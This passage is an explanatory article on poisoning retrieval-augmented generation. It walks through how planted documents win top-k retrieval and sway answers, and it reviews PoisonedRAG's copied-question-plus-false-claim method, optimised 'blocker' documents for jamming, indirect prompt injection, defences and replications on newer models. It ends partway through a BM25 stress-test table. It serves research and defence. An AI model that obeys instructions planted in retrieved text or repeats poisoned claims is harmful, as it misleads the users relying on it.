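# Poisoning retrieval-augmented generation with ordinary-looking documents

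## How a stored document comes to shape a model's answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a system searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the technique under that name in 2020. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and leaves out private material such as a company's manuals. A RAG system keeps such material in a corpus, the collection of documents it can search, and retrieves the relevant pieces for each question. Its operator can update what the system can answer by changing a file, without changing the model. Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way, as do many support bots and office assistants.

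Anyone who can add a document to the corpus has some chance of changing the model's answers. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning when it is deliberate, and the poisoned document can be a short, grammatical paragraph on the right topic. The document has to get through several steps before it can affect an answer, and it can fail at most of them.

### From file to index

Suppose a pump manufacturer runs a support assistant, and somebody adds a page to the company's wiki that falsely states that the warranty on the X200 pump lasts one year. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), divides the work of a RAG system into an offline phase, which prepares the corpus, and an online phase, which starts when a question arrives. The wiki page goes through the offline phase before anyone asks about the X200.

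A loader opens the page and extracts its text. A splitter then cuts the text into chunks, the pieces that the system indexes and retrieves separately. A chunk may be a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and neighbouring chunks often overlap. If the wiki page yields ten chunks, the search ranks each one independently of the other nine.

Many attack experiments left out the step of splitting documents into chunks. *Confundo* (2026), a paper on attacks against practical systems, points out that real deployments split documents before indexing them, and that earlier attacks worked only when the documents weren't split, for instance because they were short. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question is lost through splitting. They divided the similarity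 between the question and the document's best single chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. At a chunk size of 128, three published attacks had median ratios of about 0.30 to 0.34, while a chunk needed about 0.70 to survive the later stages of the search reliably.

Chunking weakens careless attacks, but a careful attacker can largely avoid this by writing a document in which every chunk makes sense alone. Poisoned documents that Nie and colleagues wrote this way kept a median ratio of 0.81 at the same chunk size. A document that fits into a single chunk has a ratio of 1 by definition, so chunking does not weaken an attack only one paragraph long.

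The system then stores the chunks in an index. Two kinds are common. A keyword index records which words occur in which chunks. A vector index stores an embedding of each chunk, which is a list of numbers, usually several hundred. A separate model computes the embeddings so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Many systems keep both kinds of index.

### Scores and the top-k rule

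A customer asks how long the warranty on an X200 lasts. The retriever, the component that scores chunks against a query and returns the best ones, goes to work. On the keyword side the standard ranking formula is BM25, which rewards a chunk for sharing words with the query, rare words most of all. On the vector side the system computes an embedding q of the question and compares it with the embedding c of each chunk, usually by cosine similarity:

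cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. With two numbers instead of several hundred, q = (3, 4) and c = (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling c to (8, 6) gives 48 / (5 × 10), which is still 0.96. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

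The formula does not take into account whether a chunk is true or who wrote it. "The X200 warranty lasts one year" and "The X200 warranty lasts three years" are about the same thing in nearly the same words, so they should get nearly the same score.

The top-k rule then keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, so a chunk gets in if fewer than k others score above it. When k = 3, three legitimate chunks filled the three places before the wiki page existed.

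| Chunk | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual: the warranty lasts two years | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| New wiki page: the warranty lasts one year | 0.80 | – | 2 |
| Terms: what voids the warranty | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Service bulletin: three years for pumps sold since March | 0.74 | 3 | out |

The model no longer sees the service bulletin, which held the right answer if the customer bought the pump in April. Even if the model is wary of the wiki page and ignores it completely, it still gives the wrong answer, "two years", from the manual. The new chunk causes this error just by taking the bulletin's place among the retrieved chunks.

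The new chunk only had to beat the third-best score, 0.74, not the best score, 0.82. The rest of the corpus could hold a thousand chunks or ten million without changing this, as long as they concern other subjects. Three new chunks scoring above 0.82 would displace every legitimate chunk from the results. Raising k to 4 would bring the bulletin back, but the wiki page would stay.

Systems with both kinds of index have to merge two rankings whose scores are on different scales. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the ranks. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that takes the best 100 chunks from a keyword search and the best 100 from a semantic search. Under the usual formula, with the paper's constant of 60, a chunk at rank r in a list gets 1 / (60 + r) points, and the system adds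 its points from the two lists. A chunk that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other gets 1/61, or 0.0164, so it ranks below a chunk in 50th place on both, which gets 2/110, or 0.0182. Fusion therefore puts texts that fool only one kind of search at a disadvantage. A plain sentence that repeats the customer's words and stays on the subject does well in both.

### From the top-k to the context

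Many systems add a reranker, a second, slower model that reads the question and each candidate chunk together, then reorders the list so that only the best few go on. According to Nie and colleagues, rerankers tend to rank passages higher when they are coherent by themselves and contain an answer. This puts keyword-stuffed text at a disadvantage, but not a sentence like "The X200 warranty lasts one year", which is coherent and states an answer directly.

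The surviving chunks go into the context, which is all the text the model sees when it writes its answer, including the user's question and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Space is limited, so some component has to select, order, truncate and pack the chunks. Palanisamy and colleagues treat this packing as a separate attack surface. Models tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long context, so the order of the chunks matters. Documents that look harmless individually may also crowd out the evidence together. Some retrieved chunks may never reach the prompt, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a paper on tracing bad answers back to the text that caused them, lists what the search returned separately from what entered the prompt.

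The model receives a single run of text. The operator can put labels around the documents, but the labels are text too. Most models rely heavily on what this text contains. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that when retrieved text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often follows the retrieved text if it is coherent and sounds authoritative. RAG depends on this tendency, because a model that always followed its training could not pass on a new warranty period. But the same tendency lets a false wiki page override something the model learned correctly.

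### No malformed bytes

A classic file exploit attacks the program that opens the file. For example, a PDF might declare that an embedded font takes up 100 bytes but supply 10,000. A parser that doesn't check the length copies all 10,000 into a space reserved for 100, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can get the processor to run it. Such a file is malformed, which means it breaks the rules of its own format, so a format validator can detect the wrong length. A virus scanner can also recognise bytes from an earlier attack, and once the vendor fixes the parser, that exploit stops working. Office formats do permit macros, but a macro is still a program, so a scanner can look for it.

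These tools would find nothing wrong with the page about the X200. The file is correctly formatted, parses correctly and contains no program. Its text would have the same effect if someone retyped it into an empty document. To detect the problem, a checker would need the correct warranty length. There is also no bug to fix, because the loader, the embedding model and the retriever all worked as designed. The harm comes from what the text says, how high it ranks and which other text it displaces from the results.

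### What the attacker can and cannot do

An attacker usually has modest powers, such as publishing a web page that a crawler will collect, editing a wiki, emailing somebody whose assistant searches the mailbox, or uploading a file to a shared folder. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which set the pattern for research on these attacks, adds fake news and company insiders to the list and cites an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls this insert-only access, meaning that the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. *DenialRAG* limits the attacker further, to a single document of at most 100 words.

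The attacker cannot change the user's question, the honest documents, the retriever's parameters, the value of k, the model or the system prompt. But the operator often does not control everyone who writes to the sources that feed the corpus, so the attacker can add documents through them.

Papers differ on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the internal parameters of a component, typically the retriever. This can be realistic. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, an NVIDIA RAG program whose default retriever anyone can download. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters, but papers define the attacker's remaining access differently. Tran and colleagues assume the attacker can send queries to the retriever and see what it returns, while *PoisonedRAG* assumes the attacker cannot query the retriever.

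Attackers in these experiments have another advantage, unrelated to access, because they usually know the exact question. In *DenialRAG*, the attacker starts with the question, its correct answer and a wrong answer of their choosing. Real customers word their questions in different ways, so this assumption makes the attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. The exaggeration is smaller when the question is predictable, and a question about a warranty is fairly predictable.

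Attackers also have different aims. One is to produce a false answer, as with the X200, which works only if the model treats the passage as evidence, as it is meant to. Another is to produce a refusal. A firm that wanted to hide a product recall might be content if the assistant replied that it could not tell, and a passage that makes the evidence look contradictory or unusable may achieve that. Researchers call this jamming. A third aim is to have the model carry out an instruction. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read, so that it mistakes evidence for an order and follows the attacker instead of its user.

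A filter that searches for commands will not catch a false statement about a warranty, because the statement contains none. A false answer also does harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an assistant that obeys an instruction in a document may forward a file by itself if it has the tools.

Whether an attack has worked depends on the attacker's aim. *Needle-in-RAG* ran five attacks against six models on Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries. One of the models, gpt-5-mini, declined to answer in 93% to 97% of cases. An attacker who wanted false answers would have failed almost completely, but one who wanted to stop the model from answering might have succeeded, provided that the model would have answered from a clean corpus.

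### Two conditions

Whatever the attacker's aim, a poisoned text must meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues derived and called necessary for an effective attack. The retrieval condition is that the system fetches the text for the query. The generation condition is that the fetched text changes the output as the attacker intended.

Their own version of the generation condition is narrower. It requires the model to give the attacker's answer when the poisoned text is the only text in the context. An attacker can test this with any language model, but the test only approximates real conditions. A text that works in isolation may fail when three honest chunks appear beside it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) describes the opposite case, poisoned passages designed to produce the false answer only in combination with honest ones. The broader wording of the condition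 covers such cases.

The conditions can conflict. An exact copy of the customer's question would score close to a perfect 1 and make the top-k, but it would give the model no information to use in its answer. A persuasive essay on pump warranties that scores 0.73 in the example above falls outside the top-k, so it never reaches the model.

Researchers measure exposure, the share of queries for which at least one poisoned text enters the top-k, and attack success rate, the share of targeted queries for which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. Apart from occasional successes by luck, the attack success rate equals exposure multiplied by the success rate among exposed queries, so the same attack success rate can result from very different failures.

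*ToxicRAG* (2026) compares five attacks, each with one poisoned document per question and k = 5. On Natural Questions, all five attacks got their document into the top five for every one of 100 questions, but their success rates ranged from 32% to 88% when Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote the answers. The most successful attack's document ranked first least often, for 47% of questions, compared with 90% for the least successful attack. On MS-MARCO, a collection of web search questions, the same leading attack reached the top five for only 66% of questions and succeeded on 62%. It therefore succeeded nearly every time its document was retrieved, and failed mainly when the search did not retrieve it.

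The 100% exposure rate may be misleading. *ToxicRAG* counts a hit on any injected document, including one written for a different question. Nearly half of the top five results on Natural Questions were injected, although each question had only one poisoned document, so many of the hits must have been documents written for other questions. The corpus was also a small sample, so the same documents might not surface among millions of legitimate ones. The success rates are rough because they come from single runs on 100 questions, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap between 32% and 88%.

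Changing the model affects the result at least as much. In the *Needle-in-RAG* experiment, depending on the attack, Google's small open model Gemma adopted the injected claim in 86% to 95% of Natural Questions cases, and gpt-5-mini did so in 3% to 6%. A test of retrieval could not have predicted either figure, because it never runs the model. Sung and colleagues say their own study measures retrieval failures and leaves open whether a model would act on what it received. Conversely, any experiment that pastes a poisoned text straight into the prompt assumes the text would have been retrieved, when it might not have been.

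Even with both steps in place, an evaluator has to decide what counts as the attacker's answer. A simple method is to search the output for the attacker's string, which is how *DenialRAG* scores its attacks. Dahal and Xiong compared two scoring methods on the same 100 answers from an undefended system, with one poisoned passage per question. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. String matching counted 60 successes, while a language model that judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim counted 35, with 9 more uncertain. String matching would count "One source gives one year, but the manual says two" as a success because it contains the attacker's answer, even though it doesn't endorse that answer.

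## A copied question and a false fact: the PoisonedRAG experiments

In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues split each poisoned text into two parts, one for the retrieval condition and one for the generation condition. The first part gets the text into the search results, and the second carries the false claim. They posted the work in 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Many later studies of attacks and defences use it as their baseline.

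### From one formula to two halves of a text

The attacker picks M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ. Call the corpus D and the set of added texts Γ. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k texts that the retriever returns for Qᵢ from the enlarged corpus. The attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The term 𝟙[…] is 1 if the model answers Qᵢ with Rᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

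The attacker has no practical way to solve this directly, because they can neither read D nor query the target model. Even with the model's parameters, searching for the best wording would take a lot of computation, and the result might not work on another model. Zou and colleagues therefore derive two simpler conditions from the formula. The retrieval condition is that the retriever must return the poisoned text, since Γ appears only inside E and a text that isn't returned cannot affect the answer. The generation condition is that a returned text must move the model's output to Rᵢ, which they approximate by testing each text alone in the context.

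The approximation has held up fairly well. Dahal and Xiong reran the attack on Llama 3 8B with five poisoned texts per question, then showed the model each poisoned text without the other four. In 91 of the 92 successful attacks on Natural Questions and all 96 on HotpotQA, at least one of the texts also succeeded without the others.

A poisoned text P has two parts, S and I, joined end to end. The attacker makes I first. In the paper's running example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words in which Cook, known for leading Apple, joined OpenAI as its chief executive in 2024. The attacker then gives a language model the passage and the question, and has GPT-4 write a new passage if the model doesn't answer "Tim Cook". On every dataset, the attacker needed fewer than three attempts on average.

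S then has to bring the passage into the top-k without spoiling its effect. In the black-box version, S is the question, word for word. No text is more similar to a question than the question itself, and a passage that opens with a question and then answers it reads naturally enough. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and swaps words to raise the retriever's score. This takes about 26 seconds per text and leaves S garbled.

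### The main result

The corpora held 2.7 million texts for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each dataset, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and inserted five poisoned texts per question. The retriever, an open model called Contriever, returned the top five texts, and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, wrote the answers.

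With PaLM 2, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions in Natural Questions, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS-MARCO. With seven other models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, its success rate was between 88% and 98%. The white-box attack, which uses the retriever's parameters, did no better with PaLM 2, reaching 97%, 94% and 90%. This is probably because the copied question was already enough to get the poisoned texts into nearly every retrieved place, and the garbled words added by the white-box attack sometimes damaged the message.

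The attack also succeeded on 94% to 100% of the same questions against a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages. Self-RAG and CRAG, two more elaborate designs that assess whether retrieved texts are relevant or useful, gave the false answer in 73% to 87% of cases. Checking relevance does little to stop the attack because the poisoned texts are highly relevant. An agent that chose what to search for was more resistant, but the attack still succeeded in 52% to 72% of cases.

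The system retrieved poisoned texts for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and those texts changed none of the answers. For example, a question about the number of seasons of a Star Wars series brought up a poisoned text about the number of Death Stars. An operator who checked the system with a random sample of questions would probably miss the attack.

Some features of the design make these numbers look better than they should. Without any attack, the system answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so for up to 30 of the 100 questions there was no correct answer to overturn. All the questions were also closed, meaning they had one short factual answer. Zou and colleagues chose closed questions because they are easy to score, but some of the harms they warn about, such as biased advice on which product to buy, involve open questions. They also got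 97% on a fact-checking task, where the model labels a claim as supported, refuted or undecided, but that task is closed too.

Zou and colleagues scored answers by searching for the false answer in the output, then checked a sample of models by hand on Natural Questions. The hand check gave a success rate of 98% for PaLM 2 (97% by string matching), 92% for GPT-4 (97%) and 87% for GPT-3.5 (92%). They traced one of the mismatches to GPT-4's tendency to present the false claim as fiction. Given a poisoned text about *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 answered that John Williams wrote the music in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours, which string matching counted as a success.

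These gaps of up to five points are much smaller than the 25-point gap Dahal and Xiong found between string matching and a language-model judge on HotpotQA when they used one poisoned text per question instead of five. A model given honest evidence alongside the false claim is more likely to mention both answers than one given five poisoned texts. String matching is therefore least reliable for smaller attacks, which are the easiest for an outsider to carry out.

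### What each half contributes

Zou and colleagues also inserted the two halves separately, again with five texts per question. Because the retriever also returned five texts, the share of places won in the table equals the share of the attacker's texts that it returned. The last row shows a prompt injection, which contains the question and an instruction to give the false answer, instead of presenting that answer as a fact.

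| Inserted text | Places won in the top five, Natural Questions | Success, Natural Questions | Success, HotpotQA | Success, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False claim alone | 48% | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Question and false claim | 96% | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Question inside an instruction | 73% | 62% | 93% | 71% |

Text containing only the copied question filled every retrieved place but almost never produced the false answer, so retrieval alone is not enough. It did keep all genuine evidence out of the model's input, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to suppress an answer.

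The effect of copying the question varied more across datasets. It raised success from 69% to 97% on Natural Questions and from 57% to 91% on MS-MARCO, but on HotpotQA the false claim succeeded every time without it. HotpotQA questions tend to be long and full of names. One asks whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers came from England, and any false answer to it will probably contain most of the words needed for retrieval. For a question this specific, an ordinary false paragraph may be enough without a copy of the question.

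Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that copying the question mattered less. They deleted only the copied question from the texts that Zou and colleagues had released, and their search still returned 93% of the texts for the intended question, compared with 48% in the table. The value of copying evidently depends on how the search is set up. Sung and colleagues measure how such copying affects search rankings, without a model to write the answers.

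### Five texts for five places

The headline figures come from a system in which the attacker inserts as many texts as the retriever returns. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved texts (96%) were poisoned, so the model usually had no unpoisoned texts to compare them with.

Zou and colleagues isolated this effect by fixing how many of the five retrieved texts were poisoned. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. The second poisoned text added 28 points, more than any later one. With one poisoned text, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on HotpotQA and 44% on MS-MARCO. One false text among four clean ones therefore worked in about half of cases, which is still alarming but well below the 97% figure.

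Some of the clean texts in this test may not have contained the right answer. If a retriever returns four clean texts and only one answers the question, the poisoned text competes with just that one. This may partly explain why a single poisoned text was so effective.

Adding more poisoned texts than k, the number of texts the retriever returns, did not make the attack more successful, because the retriever could not return the extra texts. Raising k above the number of poisoned texts made the attack less successful, because clean texts filled the remaining places.

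Even when poisoned texts filled all five places, the attack sometimes failed because the texts contained the correct answer. GPT-4 had written one passage about a chemically revised universe in which the acetate ion is now called the sulfate ion. When asked for the ion's name, GPT-3.5 answered "acetate" instead of the attacker's target, "sulfate". The passage contained both names, and its fictional setting gave a reason to doubt "sulfate".

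### Four simple defences

Zou and colleagues tested four defences. The first rewords the user's question before the search, so that the copied question no longer matches exactly. GPT-4 wrote five rewordings of each question. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The attack still usually worked because the retriever compares meanings, and rewording a question keeps its meaning. When Zhurekbay and colleagues repeated this defence on six newer models with a single poisoned text, success on Natural Questions fell by one to eight points.

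The rewording test also addresses the objection that the experiment assumes the attacker knows the exact question. Customers asking about a warranty would use their own words, not the attacker's. The results suggest that an attacker who guesses the meaning but not the wording keeps most of the advantage. But GPT-4's rewordings may be closer to the original than a real customer's question.

The second defence uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Unusually high perplexity can reveal gibberish, but here a language model had written the false claims and the copied questions were ordinary English. Zou and colleagues found no threshold that caught most of the poisoned texts without also removing a large share of the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old and small model, and their filter did even worse. It missed all the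 released poisoned texts for Natural Questions, whether or not they began with the question. The same method missed only 6% of the poisoned medical texts that they had generated themselves from a template. A perplexity filter can therefore seem very effective if the poisoned texts used to test it happen to be stilted.

Duplicate filtering did not change the attack's success rates. The filter computes a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and removes texts with identical hashes. GPT-4 had worded each false claim differently, so no two poisoned texts were identical. This was a weak test, because all five poisoned texts for a question began with the question itself, and a filter that looked for the user's question at the start of a document would have found them.

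But an attacker could easily avoid such a filter. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that at least eight had used poisoned texts containing the question. They also rebuilt RAGuard, a published filter, and found that it missed 19% of the original texts but 76% after they deleted the question. Some of the good results reported for later defences against PoisonedRAG may be due to the copied question being easy to detect.

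The fourth defence retrieves more texts. With k at 50 and five poisoned texts, about 90% of the context is clean, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The success rate rose again when the attacker inserted more texts. Retrieving 50 texts per question also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

Adding documents with correct answers to the corpus also dilutes the poison. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. The added documents displaced some of the poisoned texts from the top results, which cut the poisoned texts' retrieval score by about half, and gave the model several sources that agreed on the right answer.

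This looks far more effective than raising k, which brings in lower-ranked texts that may not answer the question. But Zhang and colleagues knew which questions the attacker would target. An operator would have to cover every important question in several documents. That might be feasible for a company's warranty terms, and popular subjects on the open web already have such coverage. Obscure subjects, with one legitimate page or none, would remain vulnerable.

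### Replications on newer models

PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the original figures are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a system built today. Later studies have rerun it, usually with a changed set-up. The results in the rows below all come from undefended systems and were scored by string matching.

| Study | Model | Poisoned texts per question | k | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
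|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5 | 5 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| Dahal and Xiong | Llama 3 8B | 5 | 5 | 92% | 96% | – |
| Jiao and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 5 | 10 | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 | 10 | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 5 | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 5 | 55% | 66% | 40% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 5 | 46% | 46% | 30% |

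When poisoned texts can fill all five places, the open models that Dahal and Xiong tested are about as vulnerable as the older ones. Larger size didn't help much either, as Llama 3.1 70B, which is far larger than Llama 3 8B, gave the false answer to 95% of HotpotQA questions.

The results change when the retriever also returns clean texts. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the texts that Zou and colleagues had released but had the retriever return ten texts, so at least half were clean. Llama 2 13B still gave the false answer for 77% to 87% of questions, while GPT-4o did so for 23% to 40%. Both models faced the same attack and the same number of retrieved texts, so the difference comes from the models. GPT-4o seems much better at using the clean texts.

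This improvement has not continued steadily in newer models. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, with one poisoned text per question, GPT-5.2 gave the false answer more often than the older GPT-4o on all three datasets. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 but still gave the false answer 30% to 46% of the time. That is only modestly lower than the 44% to 54% for PaLM 2, a model about three years older, when one of the five texts it received was poisoned.

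The comparison is rough. Zhurekbay and colleagues used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, which makes their test harder for the attacker than the original. They also had to get the poisoned text retrieved, whereas the original figures for one text assume that it was. Both differences suggest that GPT-5.5 is no more resistant than its score implies, and may be less so. However, the scoring could make it look less resistant than it is, since a newer model may be more inclined to report the false claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong found that, with one poisoned text on Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B's output contained the false answer in 64% of cases but endorsed it in 42%.

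They also ran the system on a clean corpus, which many studies don't do. Even without poisoned texts, Llama 3 8B's output contained the "attacker's" answer for 17% of HotpotQA questions. One likely reason is that some questions offer a choice between two names and the false answer is the wrong name, so a correct answer that mentions both counts as a success. With one poisoned text, string matching had counted 60 successes out of 100 questions, but after such cases are subtracted, the text changed the result for 46.

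Even for the same model, success rates vary widely between studies. Zhurekbay and colleagues got the false answer from GPT-5-mini for 50% of the questions from Natural Questions, while in the *Needle-in-RAG* experiment the same model nearly always declined to answer. The instructions to the model may explain much of this difference. Zou and colleagues' system prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if the texts didn't contain the answer. A prompt that gave this instruction more forcefully, or told the model to abstain when sources conflict, could turn many false answers into refusals. An operator can therefore learn little from a published success rate without knowing the prompt.

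The measured success rate also depends heavily on what happens after retrieval. Before adding any correct texts, Zhang and colleagues measured a 62% success rate for the black-box attack on Natural Questions, compared with 97% in the original experiment. Their retrieval score was 0.96, the same as the original, so the 35-point drop must come from the answering model, its prompt or the scoring, for which they used GPT-4o-mini as a judge instead of string matching.

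### Blocker documents

Jamming attacks are meant to make the system refuse to answer instead of giving a false answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov designed "blocker documents" for this purpose in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024; also at USENIX Security 2025). They count a question as jammed if the system answers it before the blocker enters the corpus but not afterwards. This definition excludes questions that the system could never answer. The original PoisonedRAG experiments did not take this precaution.

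A blocker also has two parts, one for retrieval and one for jamming. Shafran and colleagues generate the jamming part by trial and error. They start with 50 exclamation marks, try batches of replacement tokens, and stop when the target system's response contains "I don't know". This took 160 rounds on average. Their attacker doesn't need the model's parameters but must query the target system repeatedly, which the PoisonedRAG attacker never does. An operator could notice hundreds of near-identical queries. The finished text is also a string of tokens chosen for their effect rather than a readable sentence, so it is easier for a perplexity filter to catch than a PoisonedRAG text.

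Readable blockers may work better. Zhang and colleagues compared the optimised blocker with two simpler versions from the same research, an instruction not to answer and a text written by a language model to prevent an answer. On Natural Questions, the instruction produced refusals for 85% of questions and the model-written text for 87%, compared with 59% for the optimised blocker. The optimised blocker was also the least effective on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

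When Zhang and colleagues added more correct texts to the Natural Questions corpus, the success rates of all three blockers fell to 5% or less, compared with 11% for PoisonedRAG. Refusals seem harder to force than false answers when good evidence is plentiful, perhaps because there is little basis for a refusal when several retrieved texts contain the right answer.

However, a successful blocker may be harder to notice than a false answer. If the system says the X200 warranty lasts one year, a customer can check the manual and complain. A customer who gets "I don't know" will probably assume that nobody uploaded the manual, and the operator's logs will show the same reply the system gives when the corpus really lacks the answer.

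## Repeating the words of the query: a stress test of search rankings

Zou and colleagues used their copied question against a vector search, which compares meanings. Copying also works on a keyword search, where we can calculate from the ranking formula how much each copied word adds to a document's score.

### What BM25 rewards

Researchers at City University in London developed BM25 in the early 1990s. For a query Q and a chunk D, the score is

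score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl) ]

The sum runs over the words t of the query. f(t) is the number of times t occurs in the chunk, |D| is the length of the chunk in words, and avgdl is the average chunk length in the corpus. The operator sets k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, and b, usually around 0.75.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) is a weight that is higher for rarer words. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the pump manufacturer's corpus has 10,000 chunks, of which 500 contain "warranty" and 20 contain "X200". "Warranty" then has a weight of 3.0 and "X200" a weight of 6.2. If 9,900 chunks contain "the", its weight is 0.01, so copying it adds almost nothing to a chunk's score.

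The rest of the formula controls how much repetition counts. With b = 0, which switches off the length penalty, and k₁ = 1.2, the multiplier for a word is 2.2 × f / (f + 1.2). One occurrence gives 1.0, two give 1.38, ten give 1.96 and a hundred give 2.17. No number of repetitions reaches 2.2. This levelling off, called saturation, is meant to reflect that repetition is only evidence of what a text is about. Once a chunk is plainly about warranties, another mention adds little.

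Using more of the query's words therefore generally raises the score more than repeating one of them. If two words are equally rare, using each once (1.0 + 1.0) beats using one of them ten times (1.96), and using three such words once each beats any amount of repetition of one. When the words differ in rarity, repeating the rarer one can score higher. Ten mentions of "X200" score 12.2, while one "X200" and one "warranty" score 9.2. But after ten mentions of "X200", an eleventh adds only 0.1, while a first "warranty" adds 3.0.

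With b at 0.75, shorter chunks also score higher. A single mention of a query word gives a multiplier of 1.49 in a chunk one-fifth of the average length and 0.71 in a chunk twice the average length. A copied question is short and contains every word of the query, and both raise its score.

### Keyword stuffing

Web publishers exploited formulas of this kind long before language models read search results. They filled pages with popular search terms, which is known as keyword stuffing. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines web spam as any action meant to mislead search engines into ranking a page higher than it deserves. Google still lists keyword stuffing in its spam policy, with examples such as blocks of city names and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural. The policy now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results.

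Repeating the query's words works much less well on the open web than it once did. In 2018 Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, quoted Google's John Mueller as saying that keyword stuffing was popular in the 1990s and that "search engines have a lot of practice here". He also said that Google used over 200 factors for ranking. A company's document assistant may use only two, a BM25 score and an embedding similarity.

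Saturation limits how much a text can gain by repeating the words of the query, but it offers no protection against a text that uses each word once. Such a text doesn't look stuffed either, since a legitimate FAQ page has the same form.

### Five documents in five thousand

Sung and colleagues measured how far documents that repeat the query can push honest documents down a ranking. They used two public test collections. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries, which are claims to check against the abstracts. NFCorpus has 3,633 medical documents and 323 queries. For each query, they added one, three or five poisoned documents and looked at the top ten results. Each poisoned document was either the query alone or the query followed by other text, such as a sample injected instruction from a public benchmark.

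They searched with BM25, with latent semantic analysis (LSA, an older method that computes embeddings from which words occur together), and with a hybrid that combines the two rankings. In the main test they poisoned one query at a time, so the corpus never held more than five poisoned documents, or 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus.

The main measure is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten. Each relevant document in the top ten earns credit according to its rank i. If documents are judged only as relevant or not, the credit is 1 / log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.36 for sixth. nDCG@10 is the sum of these credits divided by the highest sum any ordering could achieve, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If a query has one relevant document and five poisoned texts push it from first place to sixth, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.36,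 even though the document is still in the top ten.

| Poisoned documents per query | SciFact: nDCG@10 | SciFact: exposure | NFCorpus: nDCG@10 | NFCorpus: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.465 | – | 0.267 | – |
| 1 | 0.328 | 100% | 0.230 | 88.9% |
| 3 | 0.232 | 100% | 0.186 | 90.7% |
| 5 | 0.183 | 100% | 0.160 | 91.0% |

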